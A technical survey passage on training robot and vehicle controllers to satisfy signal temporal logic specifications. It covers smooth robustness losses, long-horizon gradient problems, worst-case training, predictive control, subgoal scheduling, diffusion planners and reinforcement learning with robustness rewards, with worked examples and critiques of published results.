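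An engineer can also make the time windows trainable by replacing the mask's sharp edges with smooth ones. Kapoor and colleagues planned a path that had to stay in a target region for part of the run and also reach a goal, and they let the optimiser adjust when the required stay began and ended. The optimiser shortened it from 68% of the run to 47%. Trainable windows are useful when the engineer's first guess at the timing was unrealistic. But the optimiser met the formula partly by weakening it, so someone has to check that the new window is still acceptable.

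Computing the gradient quickly does not ensure that the trajectories satisfy the specification. Kapoor and colleagues used their fast gradient to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates a whole trajectory by gradually removing noise. Only 52% of the trajectories satisfied one test formula, and 62.5% satisfied another.

### Code generated from a proof

A programming mistake in the scoring code would train the controller for the wrong requirement. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, guard against this with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They define STL, its smooth robustness and the derivative in Isabelle. They prove that the derivative function is correct for any smoothing parameter γ above zero, and that as γ goes to zero, a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation. Isabelle then generates OCaml code, which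 PyTorch calls like any other differentiable operation.

Unlike STLCG and STLCG++, GradSTL also accepts signals sampled at irregular intervals. It measures each time window from the current sample. If a window opens in 5 seconds and closes in 10, and the next sample comes 2 seconds later, the window becomes 3 to 8 seconds. The current sample counts when the window contains zero.

In the case study, a robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It must spend 5 seconds at each of the first two places, avoid the furniture and keep to a speed limit. The starting path ran in straight lines through obstacles and had 50 sample points, placed more densely where a collision was more likely. After 500 gradient steps, the path met the specification. This shows that the gradient works on a nested formula, but the optimiser moved the path's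 points directly, without a controller or dynamics. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, 2022), which used an earlier version of the same pipeline, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated curve of 100 points while obeying rules such as "keep y at or below 0.4 until x is at least 0.6".

The Isabelle proofs leave some gaps. They use exact real numbers, but the generated code uses floating-point numbers and can make rounding errors. The first theorem holds in the limit as γ approaches zero, but training uses a positive γ, at which the smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum.

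A robustness loss can have the correct sign and a correct derivative but still give an unhelpful gradient. In Chevallier and colleagues' definition of "always", the time since the window opened enters the same minima and maxima as the predicates. Suppose a robot is 5 metres inside a forbidden zone 2 seconds after the window opens. That moment contributes the larger of −2 and −5, which is −2. The sign is right, but the value is a time, so without smoothing its gradient with respect to the robot's position is zero. Smoothing makes the gradient nonzero, but it is weak if the smoothing parameter γ is small. Changing the units of time would also change the gradient.

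### Choosing how the formula keeps score

Each of these tools commits its user to a particular family of scores. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, separates the program that traverses the formula from the rules that score "and", "or" and "not", so the user can change the rules without changing the rest. The PyTorch library, telos, handles linear temporal logic on finite runs, so its operators have no time windows. It includes 16 rule sets, along with automatic tests that search for inputs on which a rule set breaks a law of logic.

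Many of these rules come from fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Kogkalidis finds that their gradients fail in three ways:

- **Selection.** Minima and maxima send the whole gradient to one step, as exact robustness does.
- **Saturation.** One rule for "and" adds up the shortfalls from 1 and cuts the result off at 0. Twenty steps that are each 0.9 true have a total shortfall of 2, so "always" scores 0 and its gradient vanishes.
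- **Decay.** Another rule multiplies the degrees of truth. If each of 1,000 steps is 0.99 true, "always" scores about 0.00004, and the gradient is about as small.

An older theorem shows that every continuous "and" of the standard fuzzy kind is built from these three types, so searching for a better one on the same scale is pointless. Log-sum-exp escapes because it works on the whole real line, and it gives every step a share of the gradient. But its value drifts with the length of the run. Kogkalidis therefore divides the sum inside the logarithm by the number of steps m, which gives an operator called mellowmax. For "always" the score becomes

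−(1/β) ln( (e^(−βz₁) + … + e^(−βzₘ)) / m )

With the division, fifty steps that each score 0.2 give a combined score of 0.2. For a single operator over a fixed number of steps, the division only adds a constant, so the gradient is the same as that of log-sum-exp.

The correction makes "always" too lenient. If 49 of 50 steps score 1 and the other scores −0.1, the trajectory violates "always", but mellowmax with β = 10 gives +0.29. Any operator that is both smooth and idempotent has this flaw. Mellowmax may still be a good training signal, particularly for comparing parts of a formula with different durations.

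### When the current state is not enough

No gradient helps if the controller lacks the information that the task requires. Suppose the point on the line starts at 0, can move only by −1, 0 or +1 at each step, and must visit both sides within eight steps:

F[0,8] (x ≥ 1.5) ∧ F[0,8] (x ≤ −1.5)

A controller that reads only x always makes the same move at the same position. If it steps right from 0, it does so every time it returns to 0 and never reaches the left side. Likewise, a controller that steps left from 0 never reaches the right side. Every such controller scores −1.5, so training cannot improve the score.

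If the point can move by any distance up to 1, a controller can use position as a substitute for memory. It steps right at 0 and 1, turns back at 2, and returns through 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, stepping left at each. But a small push from 1 to 0.5 on the way out would make it turn back too early.

Given the step number, the network can solve the original problem by moving right for two steps and then left. With deterministic dynamics and one starting state, the step number is always enough if some list of actions satisfies the formula, because the network can replay that list.

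This argument fails when disturbances are possible. Suppose a gust can hold the point still for up to two steps. If it holds the point at 1 until step 3, the point has not yet reached the right side. The point must step right, because it needs one move right and four left, and only five steps remain. Without a gust, the point is also at 1 at step 3, but it is on its way back from 2. It must then step left, because a later gust could use up the two spare steps. The position and time step are the same in both cases, so a controller that receives only these two inputs must fail in one of them.

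A controller with memory can tell the cases apart. This memory can be a single extra input that records whether the point has reached the right side, or the internal state of a recurrent network. The chain rule above still applies if sₖ includes this internal state, though the gradient then also passes through the internal state from one time step to another.

Liu and colleagues instead train their recurrent controller by imitation. At each step of a simulated run, an optimiser finds the remaining actions that best satisfy the formula, given the run so far. A second calculation changes the first of these actions if it would cause a collision with an obstacle. The system then moves one step, with a random disturbance, and the optimiser runs again. Runs with positive robustness go into a dataset, and the network learns to predict the optimiser's action from the history.

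The network learns to output the action as it was before the obstacle correction, so it does not depend on the training obstacles being present. A separate safety calculation corrects its output at run time. Imitation avoids differentiating through a long run of the controller and lets the designer discard failed optimisations. But it trains the network only to match actions, whereas differentiating robustness takes into account that a small error in an action can matter a great deal near a deadline and hardly at all elsewhere.

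*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* trains controllers with or without memory and includes a safety correction as a differentiable last layer. In his slides for *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024), Fainekos describes training feedforward networks, which have no memory, as feasible for tasks of moderate length. He lists recurrent networks for complex formulas as an open problem.

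### Training for the worst start

A controller should satisfy its formula from every starting state in a set I, which suggests maximising the lowest score:

θ* = the θ that maximises the minimum of ρ(φ, σ) over all s₀ in I

Since the set of starting states, I, is usually infinite, Hashemi and colleagues take the minimum over a sample. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2019), in *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, instead search for the worst starting state, which is a falsification problem. Their method combines this search with optimising the weights using Lagrange multipliers, adjustable coefficients that bring constraints into the objective.

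The example of the point on the line shows why such a search helps. The point can now start anywhere from −6 to 2, but it must still reach 2 within three steps and never pass 3.

| Starts used in training | Best θ | Worst start in the whole range | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 0, −6 | 0.563 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 0, −6, 2 | 0.536 | −6 and 2 | 0.1 |

The first two searches find the starts that matter, and the third finds none worse than those already in the training set. But the program has to keep the old starts. If it trained only on the latest one, training on −6 would give θ = 0.618, and the search would return 2. Training on 2 alone would then give θ = 0.206, which scores −3.5 at −6, so the search would return −6 again and the cycle would repeat.

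In this example, the worst start is always at an end of the range, so the search is easy. For a real system, robustness is generally neither smooth nor convex in the starting state. Falsification tools therefore mostly use heuristic, derivative-free searches, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes. Such a search can miss the worst state, so finding no violation does not prove that none exists.

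Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on models of a vehicle and a quadrotor and report that it cut training time by more than half compared with a baseline. Yaghoubi's thesis, *Optimization Based Verification and Synthesis for Safe Autonomy* (2021), describes the tasks. Starting from a range of steering angles, the vehicle had to visit two goals in order while avoiding an unsafe area. The quadrotor had to avoid an unsafe area and reach its goal during a short interval. The thesis compares the method with CMA-ES, which samples many sets of weights at random and moves towards the better ones. CMA-ES uses no derivatives, so much of the time saved may come from using them rather than from the search for bad starts.

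Maximising the minimum has the same weakness as exact robustness, because only one start supplies the gradient. As a compromise, *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) maximises the average of min(ρ, γ), where the cap γ is a chosen margin, so the gradient comes from every start that scores below γ. Leung and colleagues' planning examples use a penalty of max(0, m − ρ) for a margin m. This penalty equals m − min(ρ, m), so minimising its average over starts is equivalent to maximising the capped average with γ = m.

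In the earlier comparison of five starts, the plain average was higher for θ = 0.4, which fails from −2, than for θ = 0.6, which succeeds from all five. With each score capped at 0.1, the averages are 0.064 and 0.093, so the order reverses. If the average reaches the cap, every sampled start satisfies the formula. If it is below the cap, high scores from other starts can still outweigh a failure. With 100 starts and a cap of 0.1, a controller that scores −0.01 from one start and at least 0.1 from the rest has a higher average than one that scores 0.05 from all of them. Lowering the cap to 0.05 gives the second controller the higher average.

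## Long horizons and large systems

The point on the line finishes its task in three steps, but a drone that acts twenty times a second takes 1,500 steps in 75 seconds. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step, and such a long product is often too small or too large to train with. Researchers either change how they compute the gradient or break the task into shorter pieces.

### One factor for every step

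For the point on the line, each step's factor in the backward pass is 1 − θ. With θ = 0.05 it is 0.95, and over 1,000 steps the product is

0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

An untrained controller might have θ = −0.05 and steer away from position 3. The factor is then 1.05, and the product is

1.05¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹

In the first case, a push at the start barely changes the final position, so the gradient vanishes. In the second, the gradient explodes. The derivative of the final position with respect to θ is about 4 × 10²⁴, so one ordinary update would move the weight far outside any useful range.

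Both numbers are correct derivatives. The vanishing one even reflects a strength of feedback, which erases small disturbances and with them the effect of small early changes. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a robot would arrive in time if it passed a building on the other side. If feedback returns it to the same path after every small nudge, the gradient at the goal contains almost no information about which side to pass.

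When the state has several variables, each factor is a matrix, and the product can shrink in one direction while it grows in another. If one variable has a factor of 0.95 and another has 1.05, their products differ by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³ after 1,000 steps, and rescaling the whole gradient leaves that ratio unchanged.

Rescaling does help against exploding gradients. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) trains a controller without temporal logic and backpropagates through hundreds of steps, because the controller has to learn when to store energy for later. It scales down any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, keeps the controller's transitions smooth early in training, and uses recurrent networks with gates that help gradients survive long sequences. Those measures were enough to train over the full horizon in its experiments.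 The usual alternative, cutting the simulation short, would leave the delayed benefit of storage out of training.

### Freezing the controller at random steps

Hashemi and colleagues shorten the product without shortening the simulation. They borrow the idea from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Their program first simulates the whole trajectory and records every action. It then picks a few random steps at which the action still depends on the weights. At all other steps it freezes the controller, treating the recorded action as a constant.

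A frozen step contributes nothing to the gradient for the weights, and its factor in the backward pass loses the part that runs through the controller, leaving only ∂f/∂s, the derivative of the dynamics. For the point on the line, a frozen step has a factor of 1 instead of 1 − θ. If 15 of 1,000 steps stay active and θ = 0.05, the smallest product is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49.

In the three-step example, the true gradient at θ = 0.2 was 5.76, the sum of three contributions of 1.92 each.

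| Frozen steps | Contribution of step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.92 | 4.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four totals lead the program to raise θ, but this agreement is not guaranteed. At θ = 1.1, the derivative of the final position with respect to θ is 0.09, but freezing step 2 changes it to −0.6, because the calculation then omits the correction that the controller would have made at that step. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be inaccurate and compensate by adding up many small updates, typically 30, each with a new random sample.

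The program chooses the steps partly at random. Exact robustness depends only on the state at the critical time, so the sample always ends there. Smooth robustness depends on every state, so the program divides the whole horizon into random sets. With a horizon of 9, the sets might be {2, 4, 9}, {5, 7, 8} and {1, 3, 6}, each with step 0 added. The program computes a sampled gradient for each set and adds the gradients together, so every state influences the update.

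Freezing removes only the controller's contribution to each factor, so the product of the ∂f/∂s terms can still explode if the dynamics amplify small changes.

### When the critical predicate changes

A long horizon also gives more predicates the chance to become critical, and the gradient of one says nothing about the others. Hashemi and colleagues give an example with a single weight and a horizon of 50 steps. At the 15th update the weight is 0.497 and the critical predicate concerns step 1. Its gradient recommends a weight of 0.507. At that weight a different predicate, at step 45, is critical, and the score has dropped from 8.09 to −6.15. (The formula printed with the example cannot score 8.09, because the starting state already violates half of it, but the sudden drop is a real feature of such functions.)

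Their remedy, called safe re-smoothing, uses the critical predicate for as long as it helps:

1. Compute an update from the critical predicate's sampled gradient, and accept it if the exact score does not fall.
2. Otherwise keep the direction and halve the step size, again and again, until the score stops falling.
3. If the step size drops below a tiny threshold, the weights are probably at a peak where two predicates meet. Take the next update from smooth robustness instead.

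The program can also use waypoints, which mark a rough path that the engineer sketches in advance. It first tries an update towards that path and keeps the update only if the exact score does not fall. Following the path does not have to satisfy the formula.

In the first two stages, the program checks the exact score and rejects any update that lowers it, which protects against bad sampled gradients. It does not check the smooth updates this way, which may have to lower the score temporarily to get away from the peak.

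### Results at 10 to 1,500 steps

Hashemi and colleagues used a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle moving in a plane, to test the effect of the horizon. In their version, the controller sets the speed and heading directly. The car must avoid a square obstacle and be inside a small goal region at some step in the last tenth of the run. The map grows in proportion to the horizon, and the controller is trained from one starting state. The table gives the time in seconds on a laptop until the first positive score, or the best score if none was positive after 8,000 updates.

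| Horizon | Plain gradient ascent | Plain, with freezing | Full method | Full method with waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 14 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 113 | 79 | 91 |
| 500 | failed (−1.59) | 8,566 | 2,674 | 890 |
| 1,000 | failed (−11.49) | failed (−88.42) | 1,804 | 3,728 |

Plain gradient ascent is the fastest method at 50 and 100 steps, where its gradient is exact and still usable. At 100 steps it is about nine times as fast as the full method, but it fails at 500 and 1,000. Freezing alone is enough for 500 steps but not for 1,000, so the critical time and re-smoothing also matter.

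The individual times are weaker evidence. The full method without waypoints took less time for 1,000 steps than for 500, and waypoints made it three times as fast at 500 but half as fast at 1,000. Each horizon had only one test problem, with fixed initial weights, and different weights could easily change these comparisons.

The longest task has 1,500 steps. A quadrotor must take off, avoid a 30-metre building and land gently on a moving platform between steps 1,100 and 1,500. One network with 854 weights controls both the quadrotor and the platform. Hashemi and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see which ones the task needs. Every run started with a score of −47.8, and they stopped any run that had no positive score after 300 updates.

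| Waypoints | Critical time in the sample | Freezing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | solved in 84 updates, 443 seconds |
| no | yes | yes | solved in 107 updates, 607 seconds |
| yes | no | yes | failed at −0.74 |
| no | no | yes | failed at −1.32 |
| yes | yes | no | failed at −4.52 |
| no | yes | no | failed at −11.89 |

Waypoints save a little time, while freezing and the critical time are both essential within this budget. The runs without the critical time came close to zero, and some might have succeeded with more updates.

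Controllers for large systems took longer to train than controllers for long horizons. In one task, a single network with 1,700 weights steers ten Dubins cars, whose positions make up a 20-dimensional state. Each car must reach its own goal between steps 20 and 48 and then stay for 12 steps, and every pair of cars must keep half a metre apart. The horizon is only 60 steps, but training took 2,532 updates and 6,298 seconds, about 14 times as long as for the landing. Hashemi and colleagues could not solve this task without freezing. With ten cars, 45 pairs could collide at every step, so an update that helps one car can easily make another pair critical. Training a 12-dimensional quadrotor to fly through three hoops in order took 6,413 seconds, with a horizon of 45 steps.

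These results do not yet show that the method can handle a long horizon and complicated dynamics at once. In the Dubins model, ∂f/∂s is the identity matrix, so a frozen step passes the gradient back unchanged. The landing quadrotor is almost as simple. Changing its velocity by 1 metre per second shifts its position by 75 metres after 75 seconds, so the effect grows only linearly. The 12-dimensional quadrotor has much more complicated dynamics, but its task has only 45 steps. The drone mission with 7,200 steps would be nearly five times as long as the longest task here.

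Hashemi and colleagues also note that their method needs a finite horizon and discrete time, and assumes that the controller observes the full state and the dynamics are deterministic. They add that it can fail if the network has too few weights to control the system, or so many that the optimisation becomes too hard. They trained both quadrotors from nine sampled starting states with a threshold of zero, so "solved" means a positive score that may be very small.

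### A good gradient can still lead nowhere

On long tasks, gradient ascent also tends to end at the best path near the one it started from, which may violate the formula, even when the gradient has a sensible size. For example, a path through a field of obstacles can pass each one on either side, but small changes cannot move the path across an obstacle without a collision.

*STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by optimising ten lists of actions together. Each list moves along a weighted average of its own gradient and those of similar lists, and a repulsive term pushes the lists apart so they cover different routes. The program returns the list with the highest robustness.

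Zheng and colleagues compared it with ordinary gradient ascent, using the STLCG++ library, on a 600-step path through clutter and a task in which several agents had to take turns in a narrow corridor. Ordinary gradient ascent failed on both, even with tuned settings and 100 random seeds, which suggests that restarting alone is not enough. A mixed-integer program reached its ten-hour time limit on the 600-step path. On the corridor task, it solved its linear approximation, but the solution violated the actual formula.

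The ten-list method succeeded on both tasks, but it plans open-loop for one starting state and does not train a controller. It is also slow with realistic physics. Planning the torques of a seven-joint arm took 635 seconds and reached a robustness of only 0.029. Training a group of neural controllers that repel one another would be a natural extension, but each controller would have to be simulated.

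### Planning over a short window

*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* avoids long products by training on windows of 10 to 25 steps. The network reads the current state and outputs the actions for the whole window. The robot carries out only the first action, and the network then outputs a new sequence from the resulting state. Model predictive control also replans at every step, but it solves an optimisation problem each time, whereas here most of the optimisation happens during training.

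The network chooses all the actions at once, so the backward pass runs through the dynamics without going through the controller again at each step. Each factor is only ∂f/∂s, as at a frozen step, but here every action still contributes to the gradient for the weights. Replanning provides feedback when the robot runs.

The formula must remain correct as the time window moves forward. After one step, "always stay at A from step 5 to step 10" should become "from step 4 to step 9", but a network trained on the original formula would restart the count at every step. The paper therefore adds a timer τ to the state and rewrites the requirement as "whenever τ is between 5 and 10, be at A". Other variables record the remaining battery charge and how much longer a robot must stay at a charging station.

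A controller that replans at every step can also miss a deadline if the time window restarts with each plan. Suppose the point on the line can move by at most 1 per step and must reach position 2 within three steps. From 0, the plan "wait, move 1, move 1" satisfies the formula. After the point waits, the window restarts and the same plan is valid again, so the point never moves even though every plan satisfies the formula. A timer that counts down to the real deadline prevents this. The paper's method can also add a loss for distance from the goal, which discourages waiting.

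When the predicted trajectory violates the formula, a backup policy takes over. It tries every combination of a few preset action values for the next one or more steps, lets the network complete each plan, and picks the plan with the highest robustness. If no plan satisfies the whole formula, it looks for one that satisfies at least the safety part. The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps searched, because ten possible actions per step give 1,000 combinations after three steps.

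The experiments cover six tasks. The last column compares the network without its backup policy to the best competing method other than the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples candidates and concentrates on the best ones.

| Task | Main requirements | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | obey stop signs and red lights, never hit the car ahead | within 3% of the best |
| Maze game | reach goals, avoid obstacles | within 3% of the best |
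| Ship | stay in the river, avoid obstacles | within 3% of the best |
| Ship on a centreline | also return to the centreline within a time limit | 20% higher |
| Battery-powered robot | reach targets, recharge in time | 45% higher |
| Robot arm | reach goals, avoid an obstacle, respect joint limits | 8% higher |

CEM did slightly better than the network on both ship tasks and the battery-powered robot task, but much worse on the other three. With the backup policy, the network did better than CEM on all six. On the driving task, the network satisfied the formula 95.7% of the time, compared with 83% for the best classical method.

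Without the backup policy, the network is 10 to 100 times as fast as the classical methods. The version with the backup policy has the highest satisfaction rates, but it is only about three times as fast as those methods.

The satisfaction rate here is also unusual because it is the share of short segments that satisfy the formula, with one segment starting at each step. A run can therefore score well and still contain a collision. In the paper's test with unfamiliar obstacles, one obstacle on the centreline task was moved and another enlarged. The network alone satisfied the formula in 54% of segments, but its safety rate was 6% because most of the ships hit the first obstacle. The backup policy raised the satisfaction rate to 85% and the safety rate to 100%.

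### Several controllers instead of one

A single network can struggle even over a short horizon if the best route changes abruptly with the initial state. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vehicle must get past an obstacle. The optimal path passes on the right when the initial heading is 0° or 30°, but on the left when it is 60°.

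An ordinary neural network's output changes gradually with its input, so the vehicle's path changes gradually with its initial heading. If some headings lead past the obstacle on the right and others on the left, some heading in between leads into it. Training can avoid this collision only by sending every path to the same side, which makes some paths too long to meet the deadline.

Serizawa and colleagues therefore train several controllers and a classifier that picks one before each run starts. They compute optimal trajectories for many random starting states and obstacle positions. They describe each trajectory by its distances to all the others and use a clustering algorithm to group similar ones, in this case into four clusters. They then train a separate recurrent controller for each cluster by backpropagating through robustness and control effort.

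In the test, the vehicle had 25 steps to pass through at least one of two transit regions and reach a goal while avoiding two randomly placed obstacles. Across 200 runs, the satisfaction rate was 91.5% with four controllers and 80.0% with one. In the test trajectories shown in the paper, the single controller always used the same transit region, and some trajectories ran out of time. The listed training times total 11,075 seconds for the four controllers, compared with 12,394 for the single one, but the four-controller total excludes the time spent computing the optimal trajectories needed for clustering. The classifier can still choose a poor controller near a boundary between clusters, and it cannot change its choice once the vehicle is moving.

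### Splitting a formula into timed subgoals

A specification such as "visit A and B within 160 steps" leaves the order and timing open, so a learner has to work out both while it is still learning how to move. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) separates scheduling from control. A schedule fixes the open times, for example "A at step 35, B at step 120", and the controller learns to carry out whatever schedule it receives.

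The conversion works from the outside of the formula inwards:

- F[a,b] φ becomes "reach φ at step τ", where τ is a free number between a and b.
- G[a,b] φ becomes "keep φ true from step a to step b" and needs no free number.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ becomes "reach φ₂ at step τ, and keep φ₁ true until then".

The times of nested operators add up, so the time for a subgoal inside an "eventually" is counted from when the outer subgoal is due. The controller receives the schedule, the step number, the number of subgoals reached so far and a record of any broken constraints. It trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards for approaching and for completing the current subgoal.

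Choosing the schedule then becomes the hard part. Five free times with 100 possible values each give ten billion schedules, most of them impossible to carry out. Meng and colleagues use a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward for each schedule they consider. During training, they draw some schedules at random, some with a preference for high predicted reward, and some from a list of past successes. At run time, the program follows the schedule with the highest predicted reward.

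The experiments covered five simulated systems with ten formulas each, over 100 steps, or 200 for a four-legged robot called Ant. The new method's satisfaction rate was 87.53% for a point moving in a plane, 86.46% for a 12-dimensional quadrotor and 61.57% for Ant, whose state has 29 dimensions. For the point, the best earlier method reached 84.11%. For the quadrotor and Ant, most earlier methods stayed below 10%, even though each had ten attempts per starting state, with the best one kept, while the new method had only one attempt.

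In an ablation on the point, training with robustness as the only reward gave a satisfaction rate of 11.73%. Adding penalties for broken constraints raised it to 46.85%, and adding the reward for approaching each subgoal raised it to 84.59%. The full method reached 88.99%. Distance to the next subgoal gives the learner information at every step, whereas robustness is available only at the end of a run.

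Meng and colleagues also extended the point tasks to 1,000 steps, using only the simpler formulas. Their method kept a high satisfaction rate, while the rates of the other reinforcement-learning methods dropped sharply. The gradient-based method, which follows *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, also held up. This seems to contradict the Dubins-car results, where plain gradient ascent failed at 500 steps. The method probably held up because its network outputs all its actions at once, which adds no controller factors to the long product of derivatives, and because the derivative of this point's dynamics is exactly 1. Meng and colleagues likewise suspect that it did well because it resembles trajectory optimisation.

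The same gradient-based method did well on a robot arm, much worse on the quadrotor, and failed completely on Ant. The Ant failure is probably due to the simulator's derivatives, which are inaccurate when feet hit the ground. Complicated dynamics hindered the method more than a long horizon did.

The scheduling method does not cover "or" or requirements of the form "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with no more than five free times. To handle "or", the method would also have to choose which branch to follow. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) makes this choice before planning and reports higher success rates than its baseline, with the largest gains on larger and more cluttered maps.

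### One model for many formulas

All the controllers above must be retrained when the formula changes in a way that their inputs do not describe. In *TeLoGraF*, Meng and Fan (2025) train one model that takes the formula itself as an input. The model treats the formula as a graph, with a node for each operator and predicate, and a neural network condenses the graph into 256 numbers. Given those numbers and the starting state, a second network gradually turns random noise into a trajectory.

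For each of five simulated robots, Meng and Fan generated 40,000 formulas from four templates and computed two satisfying trajectories per formula. The templates cover a single goal, a choice of goals, goals in strict order, and goals in a partly fixed order. Training on complete trajectories avoids backpropagating robustness through the dynamics, but another method must first solve all 40,000 problems for each robot.

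For a Dubins car, the satisfaction rate was 97% on formulas from the training set but only 45% on new formulas from the same templates. Both figures overstate how often a single trajectory succeeds, because the program generates 1,024 trajectories per formula and keeps the one with the highest robustness. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.1%, at least one of 1,024 would succeed 64% of the time. Picking the best is reasonable for a planner, since robustness is quick to compute, but for more than half of the new formulas, none of the 1,024 trajectories satisfied the formula.

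Speed is the main advantage. A faster version that removes the noise in 10 steps instead of 100 has about the same satisfaction rate. On a seven-joint robot arm, it was about 124 times as fast as a gradient-based planner and 61 times as fast as CEM, and it satisfied more formulas than either.

Other work applies generative models to larger systems and longer tasks. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) trains on trajectories of one robot and uses the formula to guide planning for a group, so its training data does not have to cover every combination of the robots' positions. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (2026) says that most existing approaches are limited in handling long-horizon requirements, and suggests predicting how an automaton for the formula will progress instead of every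 future state of the robot.

Meng and Fan's model is also sensitive to how a formula is written. Rewriting "A and B" as "A and B and B" does not change the requirement, but repetitions of this kind lowered the satisfaction rate for all four formula encoders they tested. The rate fell less for encoders that process the formula as a graph or tree than for those that process it as a sequence of symbols.

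## Training without a differentiable model

Backpropagating robustness through a trajectory requires the derivatives of the dynamics at every step. Sometimes nobody knows the machine's exact equations, or the simulator's derivatives are unreliable when objects collide. Reinforcement learning needs only the ability to run the system. It adds some randomness to the actions and makes those that led to high rewards more likely. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied this idea to STL with unknown dynamics. Two papers from 2016 used robustness as the reward. One gives it once, at the end of the run, and the other spreads it over the steps.

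### One reward at the end of the run

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) use the robustness of the finished trajectory as the only reward. Their formulas resemble those of STL, but the time windows are optional, so an engineer can ask a robot to put a drink in the fridge without setting a deadline for opening the door.

The learning algorithm runs the controller several times with random variations. It gives run i a weight proportional to e^(Rᵢ/η), where Rᵢ is the run's robustness, and moves the controller towards the weighted average of the variations. With η = 0.1, a run that scores 0.3 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 0.1. No step uses a derivative, so the algorithm can use either exact robustness or a smooth version. The controller is a linear feedback rule with adjustable offsets for each time step, not a neural network.

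A real Baxter robot learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster this way. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. After 80 updates, each using 10 runs of about six seconds, the robot succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials. When trained with a hand-designed reward with three tuned weights, the robot failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

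In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to reach one goal in the first task and three goals in order in the second. A well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward on the first task but much worse on the second. Li and colleagues scored both controllers by robustness, which favours the one trained on it, so the toast trials are better evidence. They also had to rescale the gripper's opening, which ranges from 0 to 100, to match the scale of the other predicates.

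### Why adding up scores fails

A single reward at the end of a run does not show which of several hundred actions helped. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn faster when they receive a reward at every step. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. When the system moves to state s′ and earns a reward r, the program updates the estimate:

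Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ · the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The update requires the total reward to equal the current reward plus the discounted total from the next state onwards. Robustness can't be written as a sum like this because it is a minimum or maximum over the whole run.

Suppose the point on the line must reach position 2 or beyond within three steps, and it first has to choose between two tracks. The fast track takes it to 1.9 in one step but ends there. On the slow track it advances by 0.8 per step. An engineer rewards each step with the predicate's value, x − 2:

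| Track | Positions at steps 1 to 3 | Stepwise scores | Sum | Robustness (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Slow | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

Step 0 is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A learner that maximises the sum takes the fast track and never reaches the goal. Maximising the sum can also violate an "always" specification. A path with clearances of 1, −0.1 and 1 metres from an obstacle has a higher sum than one that stays 0.2 metres away, even though the first path hits the obstacle.

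In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) use log-sum-exp to turn the maximum into a sum. Since the logarithm only rescales the result, they drop it and reward each step with e^(βr), where r is the stepwise score. For "always", the reward is −e^(−βr). With β = 5, the fast track's rewards over steps 1 to 3 total 1.8 and the slow track's total 7.5, so the learner takes the slow one. β has to be large enough for this to work, since with β = 1 the fast track still has the higher total, 2.7 against 2.5.

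Dropping the logarithm can lead the learner to choose the wrong controller when outcomes are random. Aksaray and colleagues state that the resulting controller's expected robustness is within ln(n)/β of the best possible, where n is the number of scored steps. Their proof assumes that maximising the expected sum also maximises the expected logarithm of the sum, which is not true in general. Suppose "eventually" covers a single step, and one controller always scores 0.5 while another scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. With β = 50, the second controller's expected reward is about e⁵⁰/2, far more than the first's e²⁵, so the learner would choose the controller that fails half the time. The reward for "always" errs in the other direction by heavily penalising rare bad outcomes.

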